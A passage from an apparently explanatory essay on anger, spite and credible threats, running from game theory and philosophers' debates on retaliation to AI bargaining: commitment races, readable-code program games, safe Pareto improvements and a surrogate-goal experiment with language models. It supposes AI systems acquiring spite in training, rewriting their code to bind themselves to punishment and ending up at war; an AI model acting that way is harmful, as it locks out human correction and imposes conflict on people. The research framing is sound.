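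A spiteful person's advantage shrinks as spite spreads, because two spiteful people always fight. Suppose everyone can recognise spite, and selfish people get an average payoff of 5 when they meet each other. Spiteful people then do better than selfish ones until they make up 60% of the population. At that point everyone averages 3.2, compared with 5 in a wholly selfish population. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that commitment can evolve even when it hurts the common good, and this would be an example.

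In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton also note that games like chicken can favour spite. They focus mainly on spite that AI systems might acquire in training, but they add that a general wish to harm others is rare in humans, while a wish to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere. The commitment theory can help explain this difference.

### Why giving way has to bring safety

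A vengeful Jones would make Smith lose $300 for stealing a $200 briefcase but otherwise leave him alone, so Smith does better not to steal it. If Jones is spiteful and would make him lose $300 either way, Smith may as well take the briefcase. He might even attack first, as many players did in games where each could wipe out the other's earnings.

The same problem occurred on a larger scale in places where people punished high contributors as much as low ones. Contributing there did not protect anyone from punishment, so the threat of it gave people little reason to contribute.

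Spite works in chicken only because the rules protect anyone who yields. Suppose the spiteful player has an s of 0.3, so each unit the other player loses is worth 0.3 to her. Suppose also that after he yields and she wins her 8 units, she can pay 0.1 for each unit of his money she destroys. She will spend 0.2 to destroy both of his units. He then ends up with nothing whether he yields or fights, so he has no reason to yield. The ultimatum game also protects a proposer who makes an acceptable offer, because the responder can do no further harm after accepting it. A spiteful responder can therefore win better offers, just as an angry one can. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* speculates that spiteful people may treat the game as a contest for dominance, in which refusing an offer deters others from trying to dominate them.

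Outside such games, a spiteful person usually has other chances to do harm, and people who know about the spite have good reason to avoid her or strike first. Spite also has to be visible to work as a commitment, yet the students in Tilburg destroyed money far more often when they could hide what they had done. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants and likewise found that people harm others less often when someone is watching. The commitment theory can explain why someone might want a reputation for not backing down, but it doesn't explain harm that people take care to conceal.

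## Is it rational to carry out a threat that it was rational to make?

In the cases so far, people got their tempers from selection or upbringing, not by choice. But suppose Jones could choose to be vengeful. If he cares only about how well his life goes, and Smith can see what kind of person he is, Jones might do well to become someone who retaliates even when it leaves him worse off. Suppose he does, and Smith steals the briefcase anyway. Suing would still leave Jones $100 worse off. Philosophers disagree about whether a fully rational Jones would sue. If he wouldn't, vengeful people have a protection that rational people lack.

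### A drug that makes threats useless

Derek Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, discusses an armed robbery that he calls Schelling's Case. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but obeying it is dangerous too, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid arrest. The man has a drug that will make him very irrational for a short time. It is rational for him to take it, because threats then won't work on him and he won't be able to call the police, so the robber will have less reason to kill anyone.

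While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The philosopher David Gauthier objected that these acts are useful, since they convince the robber that the man is immune to threats. Parfit then changed the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, and burning the manuscripts therefore achieves nothing. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to give yourself a disposition and still irrational to act on it, which he calls "rational irrationality".

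The drug protects the man by making him unresponsive to threats, whereas Jones's anger would protect Jones by making his own threat believable. But in both cases, a useful disposition leads to useless, harmful acts. The avengers in Friedman and Singh's model also acted this way when they punished a partner who had only been stuck in traffic.

### If the threat was rational, so is carrying it out

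Gauthier took the opposite view in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He held that an intention is rational if forming it gives the best expected results, and that an act is rational if it was rational to intend it. Suppose Smith will certainly take the briefcase if Jones does nothing. Jones would then lose $200, compared with $300 if he had to sue, so committing himself to suing is the better bet if it would stop Smith more than one time in three. On Gauthier's view, suing is then rational too, provided Jones was right about the odds and nothing has changed except that the threat has failed. (Some later decision theories that evaluate policies instead of single acts reach similar verdicts.)

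Duncan MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument that it is rational to carry out such a threat. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. Intending to retaliate is rational because the intention deters, so retaliating must be rational too. As MacIntosh notes, this looks like arguing that something must be true because it would be useful if it were. The argument might be defensible if rationality, unlike truth, depends on what is advantageous. But even then, an advantageous act could lead to something that is not rational.

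David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, argues that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. Gauthier replies that anyone who accepts a policy of deterrence can't consistently reject the acts it requires. But Parfit points out that the policy doesn't need those acts to succeed, since nobody retaliates if it works. Being disposed to sue protects Jones, and actually suing is an unwelcome side effect of that disposition.

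Lewis and Parfit seem to be right that the two acts should be judged separately. It is less clear whether someone who agrees with them can still form the intention. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates the difficulty. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a day. He can tell whether you intend to drink it, but he will pay even if you later change your mind. Kavka thought you couldn't form the intention, because you can already see that tomorrow you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.

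Gauthier thought a rational person would form the intention to drink the toxin and then drink it. Levy (2009) rejects this solution in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*. The reason for forming the intention was to get the money, and drinking the toxin brings in no money, so that reason doesn't support drinking it. Similarly, Jones had a reason to commit himself to suing, which was to stop the theft, but suing can't stop a theft that has already happened.

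### The bomb and the coconut

Parfit uses a second story to test Gauthier's view. Two people share a desert island, and neither can hide their dispositions from the other. One is a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, even when this would be disastrous for him. He has a bomb that could kill them both, and by repeatedly threatening to explode it he makes the other his slave. She can escape only by becoming a threat-ignorer, who disregards threats whatever the consequences. She does so, he sees that she has changed, and she is free. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut, and she knows that he will do it if she refuses.

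Parfit considers several principles that Gauthier might use to decide whether she should refuse. Under the first, which he labels (A), it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably believed it would make your life go better. She did believe that, so under (A) it is rational for her to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion.

He later moved to (B), which requires that you still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made your life go better. When she hears the threat, she learns that having become a threat-ignorer is about to kill her, so she may give up the coconut. But Parfit then supposes that she would have died some time ago if she hadn't become a threat-ignorer, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. In that case, acquiring the disposition made her life go better overall, even if she dies today, so refusing is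 again rational under (B).

She might prefer death to slavery anyway, so Parfit adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach. If she hands over the coconut, she will soon be free. It is very hard to see why she should act on her disposition and die merely because it once saved her life.

Under principle (C), acting on a disposition is rational if having it now is making your life go better. She can rationally give up the coconut, since being a threat-ignorer has become disastrous. But Gauthier's larger aim was to show that it is rational to keep promises even when breaking them would benefit you. If someone can break a promise quickly and secretly, being trustworthy is a disadvantage at that moment, so under (C) it would be rational to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it. (C) also doesn't solve the drug case. The man's madness is useful while the robber is in the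 house, so even burning the manuscripts would count as rational.

Gauthier also argued that people are better off if they accept his theory of rationality. To show that the theory is therefore true, he would need to assume something like the claim that if it is in our interests to believe that certain acts are rational, that belief is true. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for holding false beliefs about rationality. Parfit adds that the demon might reward the belief that an act is rational only if the person doing it is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. The reward would make this belief worth having without making it true.

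If she refuses, the threat has failed, and the threat-fulfiller must then decide whether to back down or explode the bomb and die with her. Exploding it is rational under (A) if he had good reason to expect that his disposition would benefit him. It may also be rational under (B), if the years of forced labour were worth more to him than the years he will lose. It isn't rational under (C), because acting on his disposition would now kill him. So the principles that would justify an honest victim's revenge would also justify a slave-owner's.

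### Gauthier changes his mind

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave up his defence of deterrence. He now compared honouring a commitment with never having made it, and found that this comparison separates promises from threats. He wrote "assurance" instead of "promise" to keep morality out of the argument.

In his example of an assurance, a farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. The neighbour will help him if she believes he will help her in return. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once she has helped him he has nothing to gain by returning the favour. She is a good judge of sincerity, and he is a poor liar.

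Two farms share a lane. The farmer at the far end stops helping to maintain it, knowing that her neighbour needs it and will maintain it alone if he has to. He threatens to let it fall into disrepair unless she helps. If she still refuses, carrying out the threat will hurt them both.

Suppose in each story the farmer values his best outcome at 10, his second best at 8 and his worst at 5. In the harvest story, his best outcome is to receive help without returning it. In the lane story, his best outcome is that the neighbour keeps helping, which she does if the threat works. The table shows what he gets once his neighbour has helped with the harvest, or has defied his threat about the lane. The first row shows what he would have got without a commitment.

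| What the farmer does | Harvest | Lane |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no commitment | 5 | 8 |
| Makes a commitment and honours it | 8 | 5 |
| Makes a commitment and goes back on it | 10 | 8 |

In both stories the farmer would do better to go back on his word, so someone who considers only the future would break the promise and drop the threat. Under Gauthier's 1984 view, the farmer should keep the promise. He should also carry out the threat if it had more than a 60% chance of working, because making it was then a good bet. Under the 1994 view, he should keep the promise, because he ends up with 8 instead of the 5 he would have had without it. But he should not carry out the threat, because that leaves him with 5 when he could have had 8 by never making it. Since he can foresee this, he can't sincerely make the threat.

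Gauthier treats threats and assurances differently because a failed threat shows the farmer that he was mistaken in believing it was his best course of action. When his neighbour helps with the harvest, by contrast, the assurance has worked as he hoped.

But a threat can fail even if it was sensible to make. If the threat had a 90% chance of working, making it was worth 9.5 on average, compared with 8 for doing nothing, and one failure doesn't show that the farmer misjudged the odds. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, makes a similar point about nuclear deterrence. People who follow Gauthier's new rule avoid the unlikely disaster of having to carry out a terrible threat, but they risk the much likelier disaster that the threat would have prevented.

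The new test also rules out some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help with a neighbour has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0. That averages 6.4, more than the 5 he gets by harvesting alone. But if he is unlucky, honouring his promise leaves him worse off than never making it, so under the new test he shouldn't honour it. He can therefore promise only that he will return her help if he is lucky. His neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help and 0 if he doesn't, so this promise is worth only 8 to her on average. She would get 9 by harvesting alone, so she turns him down.

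Gauthier's solution was to apply the test to general policies. A firm might always retaliate against competitors who cut prices, even if some acts of retaliation lose money. Suppose the farmer threatens his neighbours in ten disputes like the one over the lane, and nine give in. If he carries out the tenth threat, he ends up with 95, compared with 80 if he had never threatened anyone. Carrying out the tenth threat is therefore rational under the 1994 test.

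Gauthier still excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, where a single failure would outweigh everything the policy had gained. Suppose a threat has a one in a hundred chance of failing, and carrying it out would score −100. Making the threat is worth 8.9 on average, which is still more than the 8 the farmer would score without it. But if one of his ten threats fails, carrying it out brings his total to −10, whereas he would have scored 80 with no policy.

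So Gauthier does allow for something like a temper, provided that it has benefited its owner overall and never requires ruinous revenge. But Parfit's objection to (B) also applies to the policy version. The farmer already has the gains from his nine successful threats, and he will keep them whether or not he carries out the tenth.

### Becoming vengeful on purpose

Kavka (1978) was more interested in whether retaliation is morally right in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spying. If the enemy attacked anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and clearly be wrong. But forming the intention would very probably save at least as many lives as retaliation would take.

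Kavka concluded that the nation's leaders would be right to intend something it would be wrong to do. This conflicts with the usual idea that an intention is as bad as the act intended. He thought that idea fails here because people usually intend things they want to do, whereas a deterrer forms the intention hoping never to have to act on it.

Kavka also concluded that a rational and good person can't form the intention to retaliate, because she can see that she would have conclusive reasons not to do it. A vengeful person can form it, because he wants to punish serious wrongs however much this harms others. A good person might therefore have to make herself vengeful, perhaps through re-education, and Kavka thought it would be right for her to try. For the same reason, someone who is already vengeful may be wrong to reform if his vengefulness is what deters the enemy.

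Kavka imagined three people who must choose whether to corrupt themselves to prevent a disaster. The first refuses and lets the disaster happen, which makes her seem too concerned with her own purity. The second succeeds in corrupting herself, which makes us wonder how good she was in the first place. The third sincerely tries but fails because she is too good. Kavka suspected that we admire the third most, though she is no better than the first at preventing the disaster unless she can also bluff.

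Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, rejects the claim that good people are incapable of such intentions, arguing that a fully rational and moral person can intend to retaliate even while knowing that retaliation would be irrational. Lewis thinks the people ready to launch the missiles are a strange mixture whom he refuses to sum up as good or evil, because they did right by forming the intention but are now prepared to commit a massacre. He has some sympathy for vengefulness, which he thinks is inseparable from loving one's country, but he cannot excuse revenge that would fall mostly on people who never chose the war.

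MacIntosh's proposal makes Kavka's self-corruption part of rationality. He begins with a flaw in Gauthier's 1984 theory that he calls the reversion problem. Before an attack, it is best to be disposed to retaliate. Once the attack has happened, deterrence has failed and it is best to be disposed to show restraint. Anyone who keeps choosing the most useful disposition will therefore switch before retaliating. The enemy can foresee the switch, so the original disposition doesn't deter.

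According to MacIntosh, the switch happens because the person's desires have not changed. If she wants only to minimise harm, she will always have a reason to call off the retaliation. He argues that a fully rational person would change her desires whenever doing so would best serve her current ones. She would come to want to minimise all harm except harm done in carrying out a threat she had to make as a deterrent. After an attack she would retaliate because she wanted to, and she would see no reason to return to her old desires. But she would hold back if she discovered that no threat could have made the attack less likely.

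For Jones, this would mean coming to want Smith punished so much that it was worth more than $100 to him. That is nearly the same as Frank's theory, except that Frank thinks evolution gave Jones the desire and MacIntosh thinks reason would.

The desire MacIntosh describes still differs from ordinary vengefulness in that it doesn't require anyone to have done wrong. The threat-fulfiller on the island could acquire it too, if it helped him keep his slave. The desire also covers only threats that might have worked, whereas Crockett and colleagues' punishers in Zurich secretly took money from strangers they had never threatened.

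MacIntosh compares this change of desire to the way a rational person's beliefs change in response to evidence, without a drug or a hypnotist. I doubt the comparison holds. Evidence makes a belief more likely to be true, but if wanting Smith punished is useful, it follows only that Jones would benefit from wanting it. Lewis raises the related difficulty that if Jones implants a desire that clashes with his other desires, acting on it will satisfy that desire but won't serve his desires as a whole.

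MacIntosh's main argument is that the alternatives contradict themselves. Suppose brainwashing is the only way to acquire a useful intention to retaliate. A theory that requires people to do whatever serves their desires, but forbids them to intend any act that wouldn't, both recommends the brainwashing and rules it out. This may be a problem for Gauthier's 1994 theory, but it isn't one for Lewis or Parfit, who think it can be rational to acquire the intention but irrational to act on it.

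### When Smith has taken the briefcase

The table shows how the views differ on what it is rational for Jones to do once his threat has failed. It assumes that the threat was worth making and that nobody will learn whether he carries it out.

| View | Can a fully rational Jones sincerely commit himself to suing? | Is it rational to sue after the theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit and Lewis | Yes, though Parfit thinks he might need a drug or hypnosis | No |
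| Gauthier in 1984 | Yes | Yes |
| Gauthier in 1994 | Only as part of a policy that has left him better off overall | Only on the same condition |
| Kavka | No, he would have to change his values or become irrational first | No, though a changed Jones would do it |
| MacIntosh | Yes, by coming to want Smith punished | Yes, because he now wants it more than the $100 |

Whether anger evolved as a commitment device depends on whether a disposition to retaliate benefits its owner, not on whether carrying out a threat is rational. All these philosophers agree that such a disposition can benefit its owner.

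The question also wouldn't trouble Jones if he were too furious to think. Lewis excludes fear of "uncontrolled rage" and machines that retaliate automatically from his paradox, because neither requires anyone to intend an irrational act. But Frank thinks people can sometimes resist their anger. If Jones calms down enough to ask whether suing is rational, and agrees with Parfit, he will probably drop the case. If Smith can predict that, Jones's view of rationality has already weakened his threat. Jones would be safer if he believed what Gauthier believed in 1984, but that is no evidence that Gauthier was right.

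## Could a designed agent make its threats credible without emotion?

Jones can't adopt a theory of rationality just because it would protect his briefcase, but someone who builds an agent to bargain for him could choose how it makes decisions. The designer can make its threats credible with contracts, published code or a fixed decision rule, instead of the feelings evolution had to work through. Macé and colleagues distinguish punishing for instrumental reasons from valuing the harm for its own sake, so a designed agent might deter thieves without wanting them to suffer. To be deterred, Smith would still have to believe in advance that the agent would retaliate.

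### Reputation and hired bargainers

The most familiar substitute for anger is reputation. Suing leaves Jones $100 worse off, but if he were staying in town and suing had a better than even chance of preventing another $200 theft, he would stand to gain even if he weren't angry. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) similarly notes that an agent that looks only at future consequences won't give its lunch money to a bully if it expects that to invite more bullying. But he adds that reputation may not be enough when the stakes of a single encounter are very high, or when few others will learn what happened.

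Software could change how much reputation matters. If a company runs a thousand copies of one bargaining program, anyone who cheats one copy learns how the others will react, so each copy has more reason to retaliate than a person acting alone. But the company can replace the program overnight, and the old program's record is then a poor guide to how the new one will behave.

For reputation to enforce a commitment, people must also be able to tell afterwards whether it was kept. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments of this kind, which courts can also enforce. Neighbours or a judge can check whether Jones sued within a month, as he vowed to, but not whether he was as determined as he claimed.

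Someone without a reputation can make a threat credible by sending a delegate. Suppose the responder in the four-euro game hires an agent who must pay a fine of 1 euro if he accepts less than 2. The agent will refuse an offer of 1 out of self-interest, so a proposer who knows about the fine offers 2. But if the proposer offers 1 anyway, the responder would rather waive the fine and take the euro, and the agent has no reason to object. A proposer who expects this can ignore the contract, so it deters him only if he can see it and nobody can cancel it.

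Fershtman and Gneezy tested delegation in an ultimatum game experiment in *Strategic Delegation* (2001). Responders whose delegation was unobserved got a smaller share, because proposers thought the delegates would be more willing to accept tough offers. Proposers who used delegates got a larger share, even though they weren't using the delegates as commitment devices. So delegation can help a bargainer for reasons unrelated to credible threats, and it can hurt one who needs to look tough.

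Even a visible commitment may fail if others could misread it. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that slight noise in observing the first player's move can remove the advantage of moving first. Suppose Smith is certain that Jones has not signed a contract that forces him to sue. If Smith then sees what looks like one, he will assume he has misread it, so Jones gains nothing by signing. This depends on Smith being certain beforehand. If he thought that one owner in five had such a contract, seeing one would make him much more careful.

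### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs might solve the problem of visibility by reading each other's code. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes the best-known example, which Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. Two players each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma once. If both programs cooperate, each player gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 2. If only one defects, its owner gets 4 and the other gets 1.

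Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's program, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. The two programs are identical, so they cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submitted any other program would face defection and get at most 2, so neither gains by switching. The players don't need trust, repeated meetings or emotion to cooperate.

Defecting against a defector doesn't lower the punisher's payoff in this game, but a program can also commit its owner to punishment that does. Jones could submit a program that sues if Smith's program takes the briefcase. Smith's program reads Jones's program and leaves the briefcase alone. If Jones can't alter his program once it is running, he can't call off the lawsuit after he calms down.

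Readable code, like a visible temper, can support unfair demands as well as fair ones, and proposers can use it as easily as responders. Game theorists have proved "folk theorems" showing that players with enough power to commit can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could guarantee for themselves. The theorems don't specify which of these outcomes to choose. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that transparency might make aggressive commitments more attractive by making them more credible.

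Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, since it defects against a program that behaves identically but has one extra space in its code. Caspar Oesterheld (2019) designed more robust programs that respond to what the other program would do. Revealing the code may also be impractical, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out. A company may not want a rival to see how its agent bargains, and a large neural network's behavior is hard to predict from its code.

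### Choosing a whole policy

Under some decision theories, an agent would carry out certain threats without a contract or a program it can't change. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what situation it is in. In functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, given that other people may be predicting that output.

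Suppose Smith can predict fairly well what Jones will do. A policy of suing thieves then serves Jones better than letting them go, because it usually prevents the theft. Under either theory, Jones still sues if Smith steals the briefcase anyway, much as Gauthier recommended in 1984. But he has no such reason to sue if the thief could not have predicted his response and nobody else will learn of it.

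Proponents of these theories have also suggested a subtler way to respond to unfair offers. Suppose two players are dividing 10 euros and the responder thinks 5 each is fair. She accepts an offer of 4 euros 80% of the time and an offer of 2 euros 60% of the time. The proposer then averages 4.8 euros with either offer (80% of 6 or 60% of 8), which is less than the 5 he would keep by offering an even split.

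The 80% rule does better than always refusing when the proposer and responder disagree about what is fair. If the proposer believes he deserves 6 euros and won't offer more than 4, a responder who always refuses leaves both with nothing. If she accepts with 80% probability, he averages 4.8 euros and she averages 3.2. The rule still discourages low offers, and it wastes less money when it fails to prevent them. But she has to be able to stick to it, because each time the random draw requires her to refuse, she would gain 4 euros by accepting instead.

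For extortion, proponents recommend ignoring threats that people make only for leverage, a policy close to that of Parfit's threat-ignorer. An agent may still respond to what Parfit calls a warning, in which the speaker would not be worse off for doing what he says he will do. An example is the homeowner who says she will call the police.

Jones's threat to sue is harder to classify. Suing would hurt him as well as Smith, and he threatens it only to influence Smith. If Smith ignores all such threats, he will take the briefcase. Most people would say that Jones, unlike a blackmailer, is deterring a theft, but that judgment depends on the briefcase belonging to Jones. A theory of how agents should choose the best policy doesn't settle who is entitled to what. Two agents that refuse to give in to extortion can still fight if each thinks the other is the extortionist.

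### When both sides race to commit

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) tells a story in which geologists find oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country can use its army to demand the desert or only to defend its existing territory. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
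|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If Aliceland visibly binds itself to demand the desert, Bobbesia does better to yield and get 0 than to fight and get −3. Aliceland then gets 2, compared with 1 if both had yielded. Bobbesia would gain just as much by binding itself first.

Suppose neither country can immediately see whether the other has bound itself. Aliceland thinks Bobbesia has already bound itself with probability p, and that otherwise Bobbesia will see Aliceland's commitment and yield. If Aliceland binds itself, it gets −3 from war when Bobbesia is also bound and 2 when Bobbesia yields, for an average of 2 − 5p. If it stays flexible, it gets 0 when Bobbesia is bound and 1 when both yield, for an average of 1 − p. Binding itself is therefore better whenever p is below 25%. If both countries think the risk is 10%, both bind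 themselves and they go to war.

Kokotajlo calls this rush to commit first a commitment race. Being first depends partly on what an agent knows, because an agent that learns of another's commitment before making its own has to adapt to it. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, while it still knows little, even though all of them would be better off if they learned more about each other first. In his example, two AI systems separately resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different standard formulas to decide which demands are fair, one the Nash bargaining solution and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they end up at war.

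People find it hard to commit themselves, which may partly protect them. Kokotajlo mentions Inigo Montoya, the swordsman in *The Princess Bride*, who devotes his life to revenge only after a nobleman murders his father. An AI system might make an equally lasting commitment by changing its code. Kokotajlo also recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily, she couldn't make herself do it.

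Critics doubt that sophisticated agents would get caught in a commitment race. If an agent predictably ignores commitments designed to exploit it, its rivals have no reason to rush to make them. Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that consider only the consequences of their choices and ignore how the present incentives arose, so part of it might not apply to agents that choose whole policies. But he argues that adopting updateless decision theory is like making many commitments at once, which gives agents a reason to adopt it as early as they can. He was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem.

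Conditional commitments don't obviously solve the problem either. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. They could agree to drop their demands if these proved incompatible. But each might worry that the other would exploit this agreement by demanding more, and so prefer a demand it can't withdraw.

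### Preventing the fight

Ignoring threats made for leverage prevents conflict only if the threatener learns of the policy in time. If Aliceland knows that Bobbesia will demand the desert regardless, it has no reason to bind itself. But if Aliceland has already bound itself, expecting Bobbesia to yield, the policy leads to war and both countries get −3.

DiGiovanni and Clifton address wars that start because one side doesn't know how strong the other is. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 10, and each would lose 1 by fighting. The second country would win 80% of the time if its army is strong and 40% if it is weak, so it expects either 7 or 3 from a war. The first country thinks there is a 20% chance that the army is strong. Offering 7 would secure peace but leave the first country with 3. Offering 3 would leave it with 7 if the army is weak, but lead to a war worth 1 to it if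 the army is strong. That averages 5.8, so it offers 3 and accepts a 20% chance of war.

If the second country could prove its strength, the first would do better to offer it 7. But inspectors who assess the army would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack by surprise. A strong country may therefore prefer to hide its strength and fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that discloses the information only to a program that is committed to the agreed settlement and will disclose its own information in return. If the other side submits a different program, that side gets no information and faces punishment. The threat of punishment remains, but one country underestimating the other no longer leads to a fight. The programs must be able to verify each other's private information and commitments, which DiGiovanni and Clifton said in 2023 existing systems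 couldn't do. The scheme also doesn't make the punishment less harmful if someone has to carry it out.

### Making the fight less harmful

Oesterheld and Conitzer try to reduce the harm from a clash without changing how often either country yields. Each country appoints a commission to decide what to do and instructs it to send only a political leader, never an army. If both leaders demand the desert, there is no war, and each country gets 1. But the commissions must treat this outcome as if it were worth −3, for instance because their pay depends on it.

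The commissions then face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If those choices would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and every other outcome stays the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves everyone at least as well off however the original game would have gone. In the original game's symmetric equilibrium, each country demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. Preventing it raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

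If the countries banned armies and let the commissions use the real payoffs, demanding the desert would always be better than yielding, so both would demand it and get 1 each. But a country that had expected to get 2 because its rival would back down would reject the ban. Making the commissions treat a harmless clash as a disaster preserves whatever advantage each country thinks it has.

Each country's instructions must apply only if the other gives the same ones, because if a leader meets an army, his country gets −5 and the other gets 5. The argument also assumes that the commissions will play both games the same way because the numbers are the same. This seems reasonable for agents that care only about their pay, but less so for people who can tell a diplomatic quarrel from a war.

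A surrogate goal applies a similar idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his AI agent withdraws from a market. Bob can make the agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 and the agent refuses 40% of such demands, his expected loss from carried-out threats falls from $400 to zero.

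Surrogate goals would preserve Jones's deterrent too. If Smith's agent dreaded some harmless act by Jones as much as a lawsuit, Jones could threaten that act instead and protect the briefcase equally well. But Jones has to believe that the agent really cares about the act. An angry Jones might also refuse to accept the substitution, since someone who wants revenge wants Smith to suffer.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens either to spread rumours about a restaurant owner or to burn some of its own money unless he buys a listing in its directory. A successful model would give in to both threats equally often.

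Instructing the models to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (training a model further on examples) worked best, closely followed by a three-step procedure in which the model detected a threat to burn money, translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and responded to the translation in a fresh conversation. This procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuned models.

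The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones might follow simple instructions better. The experiment tested whether the models treated the two threats alike, which is necessary for a surrogate goal to work, but not whether a real threatener would believe that they did. The models also needed special instructions because some seemed never to give in to threats, while others gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to bake pineapple pizzas.

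### Fighting on paper

Oesterheld and Conitzer's method requires each country to verify what the other's commission cares about, which is difficult when the decision-makers are people. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's alternative doesn't change anyone's preferences. The players write their moves on paper, reveal them at the same time, and then carry out the actions they had agreed on for that combination of moves. Others can check afterwards whether they did.

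*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing. He would never concede on his own, because swerving always gets him more. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, which the players can share by paying each other.

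| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs when they write the moves down |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", for example, the second concedes and the first pays the second 3 out of the 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real collision, and otherwise they both swerve. Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5. Changing a move therefore gains or loses a player half as much as before, so a player who would have dared at given odds should still dare at the same odds.

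Without the option to concede, the total is 6 unless both dare, so payments between the players can't improve every outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld then bring in an outsider. The players agree that they will always actually swerve, but will pay the outsider 24 in total if both write "dare". Each then ends up with −9, as if they had collided. If each player writes "dare" one time in six, both do so one time in 36, so the outsider should be willing to pay up to two-thirds of a unit in advance for this promise. The players split this payment and are better off whatever they write.

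The threat is as strong as before, but a failure now transfers wealth instead of destroying it. This works only if the players can afford a payment as bad for them as the collision, a court or other authority can make them pay, and the outsider does not influence how they play. A country could not easily pay a sum that its leaders feared as much as a nuclear war.

### Why agents might refuse a safer fight

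Safer conflict could encourage people to demand more. Suppose an agent would demand 50% of a disputed resource if disagreement meant war, but 60% if disagreement were harmless. Its rival might then be better off refusing to make disagreement harmless. DiGiovanni discusses two ways to reassure the rival:

- The agent makes the same demand whether or not its rival takes part in the safer arrangement.
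- The agent makes the same demand that it would have made if it had known in advance that its rival would not take part.

An agent that always demands 60% because it expects its rival to take part meets the first condition. It fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known the rival would refuse. Researchers have not settled whether the second condition is necessary. If it is, an agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal before it decides what to demand, so that whoever sets the demand still has something to lose from a threat.

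DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe programs that keep their original demands but look for a less destructive outcome if those demands clash. For example, two AI systems might abide by the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Under the paper's assumptions, each agent would want to use such a program, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. One assumption is that each agent can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Another is that agents that refuse to take part won't bargain harder against those that do.

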